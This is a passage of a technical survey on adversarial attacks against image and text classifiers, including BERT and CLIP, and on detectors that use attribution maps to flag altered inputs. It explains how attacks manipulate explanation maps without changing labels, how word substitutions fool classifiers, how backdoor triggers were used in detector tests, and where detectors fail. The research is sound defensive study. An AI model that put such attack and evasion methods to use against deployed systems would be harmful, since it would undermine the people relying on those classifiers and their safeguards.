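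The test would need attacks that change no more words than necessary. TextFooler would also have replaced "moving" with "touching", which still adds 0.9 to the score. A good map would rank "touching" last among the reasons for the negative label, but a test that expected the map to find both replaced words would count this as a mistake. Restoring the replaced words one at a time would identify unnecessary replacements like this one, so the test could exclude them.

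### Comparing attacks with class activation maps

Another approach is to let the attack choose where to make its changes and see whether they fall in the same places as a map's highlights. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, designed an attack for this purpose called StrAttack. It divides the perturbation δ into blocks, which are 13 × 13 pixels for ImageNet, and adds a penalty to the attack's objective:

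g(δ) = Σ ‖δ_G‖₂,

where δ_G is the part of the perturbation in block G and the sum runs over all blocks. This penalty removes weak blocks entirely. At each step, the attack reduces the length of every block's perturbation by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it was shorter than that. With a reduction of 0.5, a block of length 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a block of length 0.4 disappears.

Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm. Both succeeded on every ImageNet photograph in the average-case test. StrAttack changed about 52,000 of the roughly 268,000 pixel values per image, compared with about 263,000 for Carlini–Wagner. But StrAttack changed those values by more, so its perturbations had a higher ℓ2 norm (1.06 versus 0.68).

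The Carlini–Wagner attack depended on its small changes as well as its large ones. When Xu and colleagues kept only the largest changes, so that the attack altered as few values as StrAttack, just 6.7% of the adversarial examples still worked. The locations of an attack's largest changes therefore do not necessarily form a vulnerable region by themselves.

Xu and colleagues then compared both attacks with class activation maps (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. A CAM weights the feature maps by the network's own output weights for a class instead of by gradients. They marked the areas with the highest values and computed

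IS(δ) = ‖B ∘ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂,

where B is 1 in the marked areas and 0 elsewhere, so B ∘ δ is the part of the perturbation that falls inside them. The score averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner over 500 ImageNet examples.

These scores make the overlap look larger than it is. Squaring a score gives the share of the perturbation's squared size that falls in the marked areas, which is roughly 59% for StrAttack and 42% for Carlini–Wagner. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would score about 0.55 (√0.3) if the marked areas covered 30% of it, the threshold used in a follow-up paper. If the 2018 study used the same threshold, the Carlini–Wagner attack scored only moderately higher than an even perturbation would.

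### What the overlap reveals about vulnerability

In the follow-up, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined what each block of a perturbation does. They removed the perturbation from one block of the altered image and measured how far the true label's score rose (d₀) and the wrong label's score fell (d_t). They then used the ratio r = log₂(d_t/d₀) to describe the block's role. If removing the perturbation from a block raises the true label's score by 1 and lowers the wrong label's by 4, r is 2, so the block mainly promotes the wrong label. A value below −1 means the block mainly suppresses the true label, and values in between mean it does both.

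In the examples they show, the suppressing blocks tend to lie where the CAM of the original image is high for the true label, and the promoting blocks where the CAM of the altered image is high for the wrong label. When the classifier mistakes a dog for a bullfrog, for instance, the suppressing blocks are on the dog's face. The map of the altered image exists only after the attack, so only the map of the original image could be used to predict which parts of an image are vulnerable.

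Xu and colleagues tested the importance of the true label's region, the part of the image that mattered most for the original prediction, by allowing StrAttack to change only the pixels there. In an example that turns "flatworm" into "knot", the maximum ℓ2 distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2, so the attack evidently needed areas outside that region.

Having fewer pixels to change should by itself cause some increase, but another experiment shows that an attack can succeed with far fewer pixels if they are well chosen. The researchers ranked the blocks of each perturbation by d₀ + d_t, dropped the weakest, and ran the attack again on the rest. On a ResNet, this cut the number of values that Carlini–Wagner changed from about 268,000 to 21,000. The average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 0.70 to 0.73, and all the attacks still succeeded.

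The remaining blocks form a vulnerable region much smaller than the whole image, though not necessarily a minimal one. To find them, the researchers had to run an attack and measure each block's contribution to it. Overlap with a CAM shows that attacks often change influential areas, but not that those areas are the easiest to attack. Showing that would require comparing attacks confined to the highlighted area with attacks confined to other areas of the same size.

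### Changing the map but not the label

All these tests rely on a map being a stable description of a prediction, but small changes to an input can rearrange the map without changing the label. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, credit Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues with showing this for image classifiers in 2019, using perturbations too small to see.

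A map that changes in this way is not always wrong. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two features, minus 0.5, and its input is (1.00, 0.99). The gradient is (1, 0), so the map highlights feature 1. Raising feature 2 to 1.01 changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the map highlights feature 2 instead, but the score only rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Both maps describe the gradient correctly. If the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.6, lowering both features flips the label, but lowering either one alone does not. The only minimal vulnerable region is therefore {1, 2} both before and after the change, even though the map highlights a different feature.

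In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) built TextExplanationFooler, an attack on explanation maps for text. It ranks words by how much the map changes when each is masked. It then tries up to 15 substitutes for each word in turn, rejects any that change the predicted label, and keeps the one that makes the new map least like the original. They tested it on film reviews from IMDB and MR, Yelp reviews and two sets of news articles, with six types of classifier.

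The attack lowered the correlation between the original and new maps for all three explanation methods tested: plain gradients, attention weights, and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from an empty reference to the input. In one film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18 without changing the label.

The choice of substitute mattered more than the order in which the attack tried the words. An attack that tried words in random order but chose the best substitutes was only slightly weaker than the full attack. One that kept the ranking but chose substitutes at random did little better than a fully random attack. Attacks on the label showed a similar pattern.

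Ivankay and colleagues take the unstable maps as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful. This assumes that when a classifier gives two similar texts the same label, it does so for the same reasons. Replacing a word can change those reasons, and a faithful map should then change too. Some substitutes were also poor. The most common replacement for "movie" in the IMDB reviews was "cinematographic", which a reader would notice and which may affect how the classifier processes the sentence.

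These results show that edits that leave the label unchanged can move a map's highlights. An attacker might combine such edits with a change that flips the label, which would also be a problem for detectors that rely on attributions. The results do not show whether a map would find a word that had changed the label, because the attack had to preserve the label.

Xu and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which adversarial images fooled a network while preserving the CAM for its top prediction. They suspect that an attack would be harder to hide if the maps for both the true label and the wrong one were checked. However, someone who receives a suspicious image does not know the true label and would have to check the maps for several candidate labels.

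### Vision-language models

Babadi and Karimipour studied CLIP, a family of models that convert images and text into vectors in the same space. CLIP labels an image by finding the text whose vector is closest to the vector for the whole image. To make a heatmap, they compare the text's vector with separate vectors for patches of the image. Their attack, X-Shift, moves the patch vectors closer to the vector for an unrelated text, such as "ground", while keeping the whole-image vector close to that of the original label, such as "bench".

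They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack. A lower value means the map changed more.

| Image collection | Overlap of top patches | Approximate share of top patches that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

The ranges cover three versions of CLIP. No label's probability changed by more than about 0.004. The last column follows from the overlap, because two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members.

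Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker can manipulate these explanations arbitrarily, but the averages suggest more limited control, since most of the top patches stayed in place on every collection. The attack still exposes a weakness in this kind of heatmap. The label depends on the vector for the whole image, so the patch vectors can change without affecting it. A change in the heatmap may therefore have nothing to do with how CLIP chose its label.

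### Sparser maps after adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier and its gradient map. Several earlier studies found that gradient maps became sparser after such training, with high values on fewer pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. For a small ε, the worst attack works as it does on a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights, and changes the score by about

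ε Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| = ε‖∇f(x)‖₁.

Adversarial training is designed to keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change, so it favours classifiers whose gradient has a small ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries).

Penalising the ℓ1 norm tends to produce zeros. Suppose a linear classifier must give the input (2, 1) a score of 2. The weights (0.8, 0.4) achieve this with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and their absolute values add up to 1.2. The weights (1, 0) give the same score, but their absolute values add up to only 1. The ℓ1 penalty therefore favours the second classifier, which does not use feature 2 and whose gradient map has a single non-zero entry.

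The argument depends on how the attacker's perturbation is limited. A limit on the largest change to any pixel leads to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. A limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm leads instead to a penalty on the gradient's ℓ2 norm, which would favour (0.8, 0.4) in this example. The theory therefore does not predict the same sparsity after training against ℓ2 attacks.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this argument for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. For certain loss functions, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an extra penalty for how much allowed changes can shift the score. Their theorem also includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. It lets the amount of training data and the number of hidden units grow without limit, while ε and the weight decay shrink towards zero at matching rates. Along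 some subsequence, the trained networks then approach a classifier that minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × complexity of f

among all the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss. The constant α is the limit of the ratio of weight decay to ε, and the complexity term measures how large the network's weights need to be.

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and it assumes that training nearly reaches the best solution. It also describes a choice among equally accurate classifiers, so the penalty has no effect in the limit if only one classifier achieves the lowest expected loss. A small average ℓ1 norm of the gradient makes zeros more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Lunk and colleagues also report experiments in which adversarial training reduced this norm and made the maps sparser.

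Sparser gradients help locate vulnerability to very small changes, because the few pixels with large gradients account for most of the damage such changes can do. The gradient is less informative about large changes, and Zhao and colleagues still found individual pixels that could each flip the label after adversarial training. The sparser map also comes from the retrained network, so it does not show where the original network was weak.

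## Detectors that use attributions to find altered inputs

Attribution-based detectors check for tampering without access to the original input. They measure the usual patterns of attributions for unaltered inputs, and often for altered ones too, then compare each new input's attributions with those patterns.

Every detector in this group classifies the whole input as altered or unaltered. Some also return the altered positions, and a few return a corrected input. A detector can classify inputs very accurately without identifying any altered pixels or words. All these outputs concern tampering that has already happened, not vulnerability before an attack.

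### Image detectors

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, look for patches that change a classifier's label on almost any image. Despite its name, SentiNet has nothing to do with sentiment. It works in five steps:

1. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and keeps the area where the map exceeds 15% of its highest value.
2. This area may cover a real object as well as a patch. SentiNet therefore classifies separate segments of the image, takes the two most confident other labels, and subtracts their Grad-CAM areas from the first one. The original area also remains a candidate.
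3. It pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean images and counts how many receive the suspicious label.
4. It fills the region with noise, pastes it again and records the classifier's average confidence.
5. It compares the results of steps 3 and 4 with those for clean inputs and flags any input that falls well outside their range.

Suppose pasting a region onto 100 clean images makes the classifier give 90 of them the suspicious label, while noise of the same shape leaves its confidence high. The region's content must then be responsible, so the region is probably an adversarial patch. If the noise also lowers the classifier's confidence, the region may be hiding the objects.

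SentiNet detected 96.2% of attacked images on average and correctly accepted 95.4% of clean ones. The attacks included patches and two methods that plant a hidden trigger in the network beforehand. These rates measure how often SentiNet correctly judged an image as attacked or clean, not how accurately it located the altered region. The pasting test also depends on the patch fooling the network when added to other images, so it may miss a change tailored to one image, such as a single altered pixel.

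Other image detectors learn from the attributions directly. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2020) trained a detector on "SHAP signatures", the patterns that Shapley values form in normal and adversarial images. They computed these values for units inside the network, so a signature does not correspond to a location in the image. ML-LOO occludes one feature at a time and treats an unusual spread in the resulting values as a sign of an attack. Like the SHAP detector, it reports only whether an image is adversarial, not which part was altered.

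*Explanation-based Adversarial Detection with Noise Reduction*, by Su, Yang and colleagues, presents EXPLAINER, a more recent detector that needs no training. EXPLAINER makes an explanation map of the image, smooths the image to remove noise, and makes a second map from the smoothed image. It compares the Shannon entropy of the two maps, a measure of how unpredictable their values are. If the entropy falls after smoothing, EXPLAINER classifies the image as normal, and otherwise as adversarial.

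On handwritten digits from MNIST, EXPLAINER detected between 98.8% and 99.9% of adversarial examples from five attacks. An older detector, MagNet, did slightly better on two of the five. The paper reports similar results on ImageNet but gives no false alarm rate. That rate matters because, although smoothing is expected to barely affect the map of a normal image, even a tiny rise in entropy would be enough to flag one. EXPLAINER reduces each map to a single number, so it can't show which parts of an input were altered, and its tests did not include text.

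A 2023 detector feeds image features to a network designed for sentiment analysis. It uses only that network's architecture and does not test localisation in text.

### Removing one word at a time

Detectors for text replace image features with words. *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (2022) does this with Shapley values. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, use a simpler score based on occlusion. They replace word wᵢ with an "unknown word" marker and compute

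WDR(wᵢ) = score of the predicted label − highest score of any other label.

The predicted label is the one the classifier gave the full text. The scores are logits, the classifier's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. A negative WDR (word-level differential reaction) means that the label changes when the word is missing.

In one negative film review, an attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", which made the classifier label the review positive. The positive label led the negative label by 4.02, but trailed it by 3.64 without "tough" and by 2.75 without "silly". In the original review, the negative label led by 6.89 and still led by 3.43 without "worst".

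The detector is a set of small decision trees that receives all the WDR scores of a text, sorted by size. Sorting discards the order of the words, so the detector can only classify the whole text as altered or unaltered. The unsorted scores might identify the altered words, as they do in this review, but Mosca and colleagues did not measure how often they do.

The detector was trained on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On new reviews of the same kind, its F1 score was 92.1, compared with 89.5 for FGWS, an earlier detector that relies on how rare the substituted words are. F1 combines the share of altered texts that a detector finds (its recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

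The method has trouble when a genuine review depends on one word. The linear classifier from the earlier five-word example gives the altered review, "The film was softly moving", a score of −0.2, so the negative label leads by 0.2. Removing "softly" raises the score to 0.3, which gives this word a WDR of −0.3. The other words all have a positive WDR, so WDR correctly identifies "softly" as the altered word. But the original review, "The film was quietly moving", scores 0.5, and removing "moving" lowers this to −0.6, which gives "moving" a WDR of −0.6. This is lower than any WDR in the altered review, so the genuine review looks more suspicious.

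The results on short texts fit this example. When Mosca and colleagues applied the detector trained on IMDB to single sentences from MR, recall was still 85.1%, but F1 fell to 74.1. These figures imply that the detector also flagged more than a third of the unaltered sentences. The researchers give the same explanation, that short texts often contain a few words that matter a lot.

False alarms are a problem for long reviews too if attacks are rare. In one IMDB test, where half the reviews were altered, the detector flagged 95.2% of the altered reviews and 10.5% of the unaltered ones. If only one review in 100 were altered, the detector would flag about 95 altered reviews and 1,040 unaltered ones out of 10,000, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

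### Correcting a suspicious review

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines a detector with a corrector. The detector scores each word with four methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and layerwise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer. An LSTM processes each method's scores in word order, and a final layer combines the four results to classify the input as altered or unaltered.

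If the verdict is "adversarial", the corrector uses the plain gradient to pick suspect words. With R as the size of a word's score, a word is suspect if

R > R_min + β(R_max − R_min).

If the scores in a review run from 0.1 to 1.1 and β is 0.4, every word above 0.5 is suspect. The corrector replaces each suspect word with its most frequent synonym and classifies the review again. This step would fail on "The film was softly moving", because every word has the same gradient in that linear classifier, so none exceeds the threshold.

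On real classifiers, the correction restored most of the lost accuracy. The table gives accuracy on IMDB, with ranges that cover four attacks.

| Classifier | No attack | No attack, with TextShield | Under attack | Under attack, with TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.7% | 87.0% | 2.3–13.3% | 74.0–75.0% |
| LSTM | 87.3% | 86.0% | 2.2–8.3% | 74.0–79.4% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 88.3% | 24.5–40.7% | 86.5–90.5% |

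Shen and colleagues did not check whether the suspect words were the ones the attack had altered. Recovering the correct label is weak evidence that they were, because changing a word the attack left alone may also recover it. Synonym encoding, a defence that gives synonyms the same representation, doesn't look for altered words, yet it reached 85.5% to 88.4% accuracy with BERT under the same attacks.

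Choosing words by gradient helped the corrector, whether or not those were the altered words. Accuracy on adversarial texts was 7 to 11 points lower when the corrector replaced rare words instead, and 6 to 7 points lower when it replaced nouns and verbs.

### Checking whether the right words were found

In *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023) compare the words their system picks with the words that were actually altered. IT-DT is an earlier version of the Alert-ME system. They tested IT-DT on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with film reviews from IMDB and SST-2, Yelp reviews and news articles.

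IT-DT computes its main word score from attention weights, which set how much each word influences the others in a transformer such as BERT. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative results to zero, averages the results within each layer, and sums these averages across layers. The detector uses summary statistics of these scores, such as their mean, variance and entropy, rather than the individual scores, along with similar statistics for attention gradients and word frequencies. Its F1 scores on the three sets of reviews ranged from 93 to 96.

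For a text that the detector has flagged, IT-DT suspects a word for any of three reasons:

- Its attention score is in the top quarter for that text.
- Masking it lowers the classifier's confidence in the predicted label by more than 0.3.
- It is rare in the training data.

Together, these rules found 76% of the altered words and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. About 60% of the flagged words had been altered. These are medians across the tests, which include the news articles. IT-DT found 84% of the words altered by PWWS and 77% of those altered by TextFooler. It missed more than half of the words altered by BAE, which uses BERT to suggest substitutes that fit the context, or by an adjusted version of TextFooler that replaces fewer words.

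Sabir and colleagues also tested each rule separately:

| Rule | Altered words found | F1 for words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 65.6% | 60.2 |
| Masking | 60.3% | 57.8 |
| Rarity | 58.3% | 59.0 |

Word rarity did almost as well as the attention score, even though it is computed without the classifier. Much of the success in finding altered words may therefore come from attackers' tendency to choose unusual synonyms. Genuine reviews that contain unusual words would look suspicious for the same reason.

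To correct a text, IT-DT tries replacing suspect words with synonyms, words that BERT predicts from the context, and words with similar embeddings. It favours substitutes that are frequent, similar to the suspect word and effective at changing the prediction. It stops when the label has changed and the detector no longer flags the text. After three failed attempts, it sends the text to a person for review.

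When there are only two labels, changing a wrong label always corrects it. This probably helps explain why IT-DT restored the correct label for 94% to 95% of detected texts on the sentiment datasets but only 82% on the news articles, which have four labels. But when the detector flags an unaltered text, changing a correct label introduces an error. About 55% of the unaltered texts it flagged ended up with the wrong label, and the system referred only about a quarter of these errors for human review. Roughly four in ten false alarms therefore led to an error without a warning.

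Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, a detector presented at the AAAI conference, use a ranking to decide which words to test. GPS ranks the words by the length of their gradients and masks the top 20 one at a time. For each masked word, it measures how far the classifier's internal vector for the whole text turns:

s = 1 − cos(e, e′),

where e is the vector for the full text and e′ the vector with the word masked. If the vector doesn't turn, s is zero, and if it turns by 60 degrees, s is 0.5. An LSTM then reads the sensitivities and gradient scores in word order and gives a verdict.

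On IMDB and Yelp reviews, GPS correctly classified 75.5% to 96.8% of texts, depending on the attack and the classifier. The abstract's figure of "over 85%" does not hold for three of these 12 tests, all with BERT-Attack, which also uses BERT to find substitutes. A detector based on how sharply the classifier's loss rises around the input did better than GPS in all four tests with that attack.

Tuck and Verma found that masking a word moved the vector about 1.93 times as far in altered texts as in unaltered ones. The ratio was still 1.88 when they chose the words at random. Altered texts thus seem less stable almost everywhere, not only at the altered words, so a detector can judge accurately whether a text was altered without locating the changes. On IMDB reviews altered by DeepWordBug, which misspells words, random masking reached 93% to 94% accuracy, compared with 96% to 97% for gradient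 ranking.

They also scored the rankings with NDCG, which gives more credit for altered words near the top of the list. If a text has one altered word, the score is 1 if that word is ranked first and 0.5 if it is ranked third. On Yelp, rankings with higher scores tended to lead to more accurate detection (a correlation of 0.72). On IMDB, the correlation was 0.26 and could have been due to chance. A more accurate detector is therefore not necessarily better at finding the altered words.

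The gradient still helped find the altered words. On Yelp reviews classified by RoBERTa, the 20 words ranked highest by gradient included more than 80% of the altered ones when the attack had changed one to six words. Twenty random words from a typical review of about 150 would include only 13% on average. But at least 14 of the 20 highest-ranked words were unaltered, so a person would still have to pick out the altered ones.

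This test may also overstate how well the gradient detects tampering. TextFooler picks influential words to replace, so those positions may have ranked highly before the attack. A useful control would be to rank the words of the original review and see how highly the same positions rank. If the result were similar, the ranking would mostly show which words attackers tend to replace and would give little evidence of whether a review had been altered.

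TextDefense (2025), which Tuck and Verma cite, flags a text by the spread of its word-importance scores. ML-LOO uses a similar idea for images.

### Unseen attacks and classifiers

A detector may learn patterns specific to the attacks in its training data instead of general signs of tampering. Shen and colleagues therefore tested TextShield's detector on each of four attacks after training it on the other three. With BERT as the classifier, F1 ranged from 91.8 to 96.6 on IMDB and from 91.0 to 97.5 on Yelp. However, two of the four attacks were the population search of Alzantot and colleagues and an improved version of it, so an unseen attack could closely resemble one from training. Shen and colleagues also tested the detector on BERT-Attack, but this was not an unseen attack because the training data included examples of it.

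TextShield's F1 scores were a few points higher than those listed for the WDR detector. Shen and colleagues attribute the WDR scores to the paper by Mosca and colleagues, but that paper contains no test against Alzantot's attack, so the size of the advantage is hard to verify.

Other tests changed one condition at a time. The first F1 column below is for test data that match the training data, and the second is for the new attack or classifier. Tuck and Verma rebuilt TextShield from its description because they could not find the official code.

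| Detector | Trained on → tested on | F1, same conditions | F1, new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | PWWS → TextFooler | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| WDR | PWWS → BAE | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| WDR | DistilBERT → BERT | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| WDR | DistilBERT → LSTM | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| GPS | TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 90.4 | 83.9 |
| GPS | DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 94.3 | 64.9 |
| GPS | RoBERTa → DeBERTa | 88.6 | 82.7 |
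| TextShield, rebuilt | TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| TextShield, rebuilt | DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| TextShield, rebuilt | RoBERTa → DeBERTa | 83.5 | 82.2 |

The WDR tests used IMDB reviews. The GPS and TextShield tests used IMDB and Yelp reviews for new attacks and added news articles for new classifiers.

Most of the losses are moderate. The largest came from training on misspellings (DeepWordBug) and testing on substitutes that fit the context (BERT-Attack). In the reverse direction, GPS improved slightly, from 84.4 to 86.2. A varied set of attacks in the training data may therefore matter more than the choice of attribution method. GPS lost little performance on new data when the reviews were of similar length. When trained on Yelp, its F1 was 87.8 on IMDB, compared with 88.3 on Yelp.

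These scores all measure the verdict on whether an input was altered. Sabir and colleagues also tested whether IT-DT could find the words altered by A2T, an unseen attack that uses gradients to choose words and embeddings to replace them. IT-DT found about 80% of them, close to its result for TextFooler. Its overall accuracy against A2T was 87%, but this figure counts a wrong label as a success if IT-DT flagged the input for human review.

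Attackers who know how a detector works can design attacks to evade it. Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet withstood seven such attacks that they designed themselves. Mosca and colleagues left this test of their detector to future work.

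## Methods tried on both images and text, and what limits them

Comparing images with text requires a score that means the same for a pixel as for a word. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the size of the smallest change that flips the predicted label when only some features can be altered. The paper computed this score for handwritten digits, photographs and short texts.

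### Robustness-S

For a set S of features, Robustness-S is

min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for all i outside S,

where f is the classifier's label. A low value means that an attacker needs only a small change within S. In the three-feature example, if the size of δ is its largest single change, Robustness-S is the required fall in the score, 0.35, divided by the summed sizes of the weights in S. This gives 0.35/3 ≈ 0.117 for {3}, 0.35/1.4 = 0.25 for {1, 2} and 0.35 for {1}.

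A set is a vulnerable region for a bound ε exactly when its Robustness-S is at most ε. With the earlier limit of 0.3, {3} and {1, 2} are vulnerable regions and {1} is not, which matches the contrastive explanations. Hsieh and colleagues also compute the score for the features outside S. A higher value is better here, because S is sufficient for every bound below that value. Fixing feature 3 leaves the attacker with {1, 2} and gives a score of 0.25, compared with 0.103 when feature 1 is fixed and the attacker has {2, 3}. Both versions therefore favour feature 3 as the single most important feature, similar to how the hitting-set duality relates the two kinds of explanation.

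Nobody can compute the exact value for a large network, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient and resets the features outside S after each one. They then use binary search to search for the smallest perturbation that still succeeds. The result is an upper bound on the exact value, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

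Each attribution map is scored by taking its top 5% of features as S, then its top 10%, and so on up to 45%, and calculating the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means the map ranks vulnerable features higher. The size of a perturbation in these experiments is its ℓ2 norm.

### How Greedy-AS chooses features

The simplest way to build a vulnerable set is to add one feature at a time, always choosing the one that lowers Robustness-S the most. Hsieh and colleagues call this method Greedy. Because it adds features one at a time, it can miss those that matter only in combination.

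| Features the attacker may change | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | (5) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The greedy method starts with C and then adds A or B, which gives 2.5, although A and B together need only 1. The 5 is a placeholder, because no attack can succeed without changing anything.

Greedy-AS, short for greedy by set aggregation score, judges each feature in the company of others:

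1. It starts with no chosen features.
2. It draws random subsets of the remaining features (5,000 in the experiments), adds each to the chosen features, and estimates Robustness-S for the combined set.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts these estimates from the features present in each subset.
4. It chooses the features with the lowest coefficients, taking the best 5% at a time.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the set is large enough.

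If the fit includes every subset, a feature's coefficient is the average change in Robustness-S when that feature joins a subset. This is the Banzhaf value from game theory, which, unlike the Shapley value, gives every subset equal weight. In the example, it is −1.525 for A and B and −1.275 for C, and the stand-in affects all three equally. If Greedy-AS takes one feature at a time and starts with A, the next coefficients are −2.3 for B and −0.8 for C, so it adds B and finds the pair.

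Judging features in groups made a large difference on images. On MNIST digits, the area was 171.6 for Greedy and 82.8 for Greedy-AS. On ImageNet photographs, it was 58.5 for Greedy and 44.0 for Greedy-AS. A single round of the regression already reached 83.6 on MNIST and 47.1 on ImageNet.

### Scores on images and on text

The text experiment used Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions and answers in ten topic categories such as science and health. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions, with 71% accuracy. Hsieh and colleagues scored this experiment the same way as the images, using the five highest-ranked words and allowing every number in those words' embeddings to change. The table gives the area under the Robustness-S curve, averaged over 100 examples. Lower values are better, and values can only be compared within a column.

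| Ranking | MNIST | ImageNet | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 44.0 | 2.41 |
| Plain gradient | 91.7 | 45.5 | 2.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.0 | 46.3 | 3.14 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 60.0 | 3.34 |
| Occlusion | 104.4 | 58.5 | 4.04 |
| Random | 193.8 | 56.1 | 7.64 |

Greedy-AS came first on all three, as expected, because it optimises the measure used to score it. Its lead over the plain gradient on ImageNet was not statistically significant, and it took 136 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.024 seconds for the gradient. SHAP and occlusion did worse than a random ranking on ImageNet, which is further evidence that a feature's influence can be a poor guide to its vulnerability.

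The linear case offers one explanation for the plain gradient's good results. If the score is linear, the ℓ2 version of Robustness-S is the score divided by the length of the weight vector restricted to S, so no ranking can beat ordering the features by the size of their gradient. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient also benefits from needing no reference value. The PGD attack follows gradients too, so the measure may favour rankings based on them.

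Thirty people marked the words most relevant to each text's topic, and the words Greedy-AS chose matched theirs best overall. But people may recognise the words that indicate a topic without knowing which ones an attacker could exploit.

### The same measure for film reviews

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) applied nearly the same measure, which they call sensitivity, to sentiment instead of topics, using SST-2 film reviews and Yelp reviews. They also used a removal score, which is how far the classifier's support for its original label falls when the highest-ranked words are removed. A high removal score and a low sensitivity score are better. The results below are for BERT, with 200 texts from each dataset.

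| Word ranking | SST-2, removal | SST-2, sensitivity | Yelp, removal | Yelp, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.285 | 1.022 |
| Plain gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.273 | 1.034 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.480 | 1.135 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.511 | 1.260 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.417 | 1.350 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.240 | 1.363 |
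| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | 0.166 | 1.641 |

VaPGD, the paper's own method, uses a PGD attack to move all the words of a text slightly, then ranks them by how far each one moved. With a single step, it reduces to the plain gradient, and with more steps it was only about 1% better in the paper's tests.

On real sentiment classifiers, LIME was best at finding influential words, whose removal weakens the prediction, while VaPGD and the plain gradient were best at finding vulnerable words, where a small change overturns it. The removal score misses words that oppose the predicted label. In one text that the classifier labelled positive, removing "hate" would barely affect the prediction, but making the word more negative might flip the label.

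The plain gradient thus comes close to the best available ranking for photographs, topics and sentiment. However, this result uses a measure that allows the same size of change at every position, whereas the changes available in text depend on each word's list of substitutes.

### Maximal safe radius

Researchers who verify image classifiers use the maximal safe radius, the largest distance within which no change to an input alters its label. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this measure to text in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. They let only a chosen set of words vary and measure distance between embeddings. The radius is then the same quantity as Robustness-S, but they compute both upper and lower bounds on it.

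Tools that track ranges of values through a network, as EVA does, compute the lower bound. For the upper bound, a tree search replaces words in the text with other real words, focusing on the replacements that most reduce the classifier's confidence. It considers up to 1,000 or 10,000 of each word's nearest neighbours and keeps those with a suitable part of speech. The distance to any replacement that changes the label is an upper bound.

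If the lower bound for a word exceeds the diameter of the embedding space, no replacement for that word can change the label. La Malfa and colleagues found such words in IMDB reviews when they used ten-dimensional embeddings. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. On SST, the average lower bound for a convolutional network fell from 27.8% of the diameter with five dimensions to 0.2% with 100.

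The two bounds were also far apart. On SST with 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings, the lower bound averaged 0.7% of the diameter and the upper bound 64.6%. This is partly because the upper bound is set to 100% for a word when the search finds no successful replacement. Ranking words by the lower bound may still give a very different order from ranking them by the true radius.

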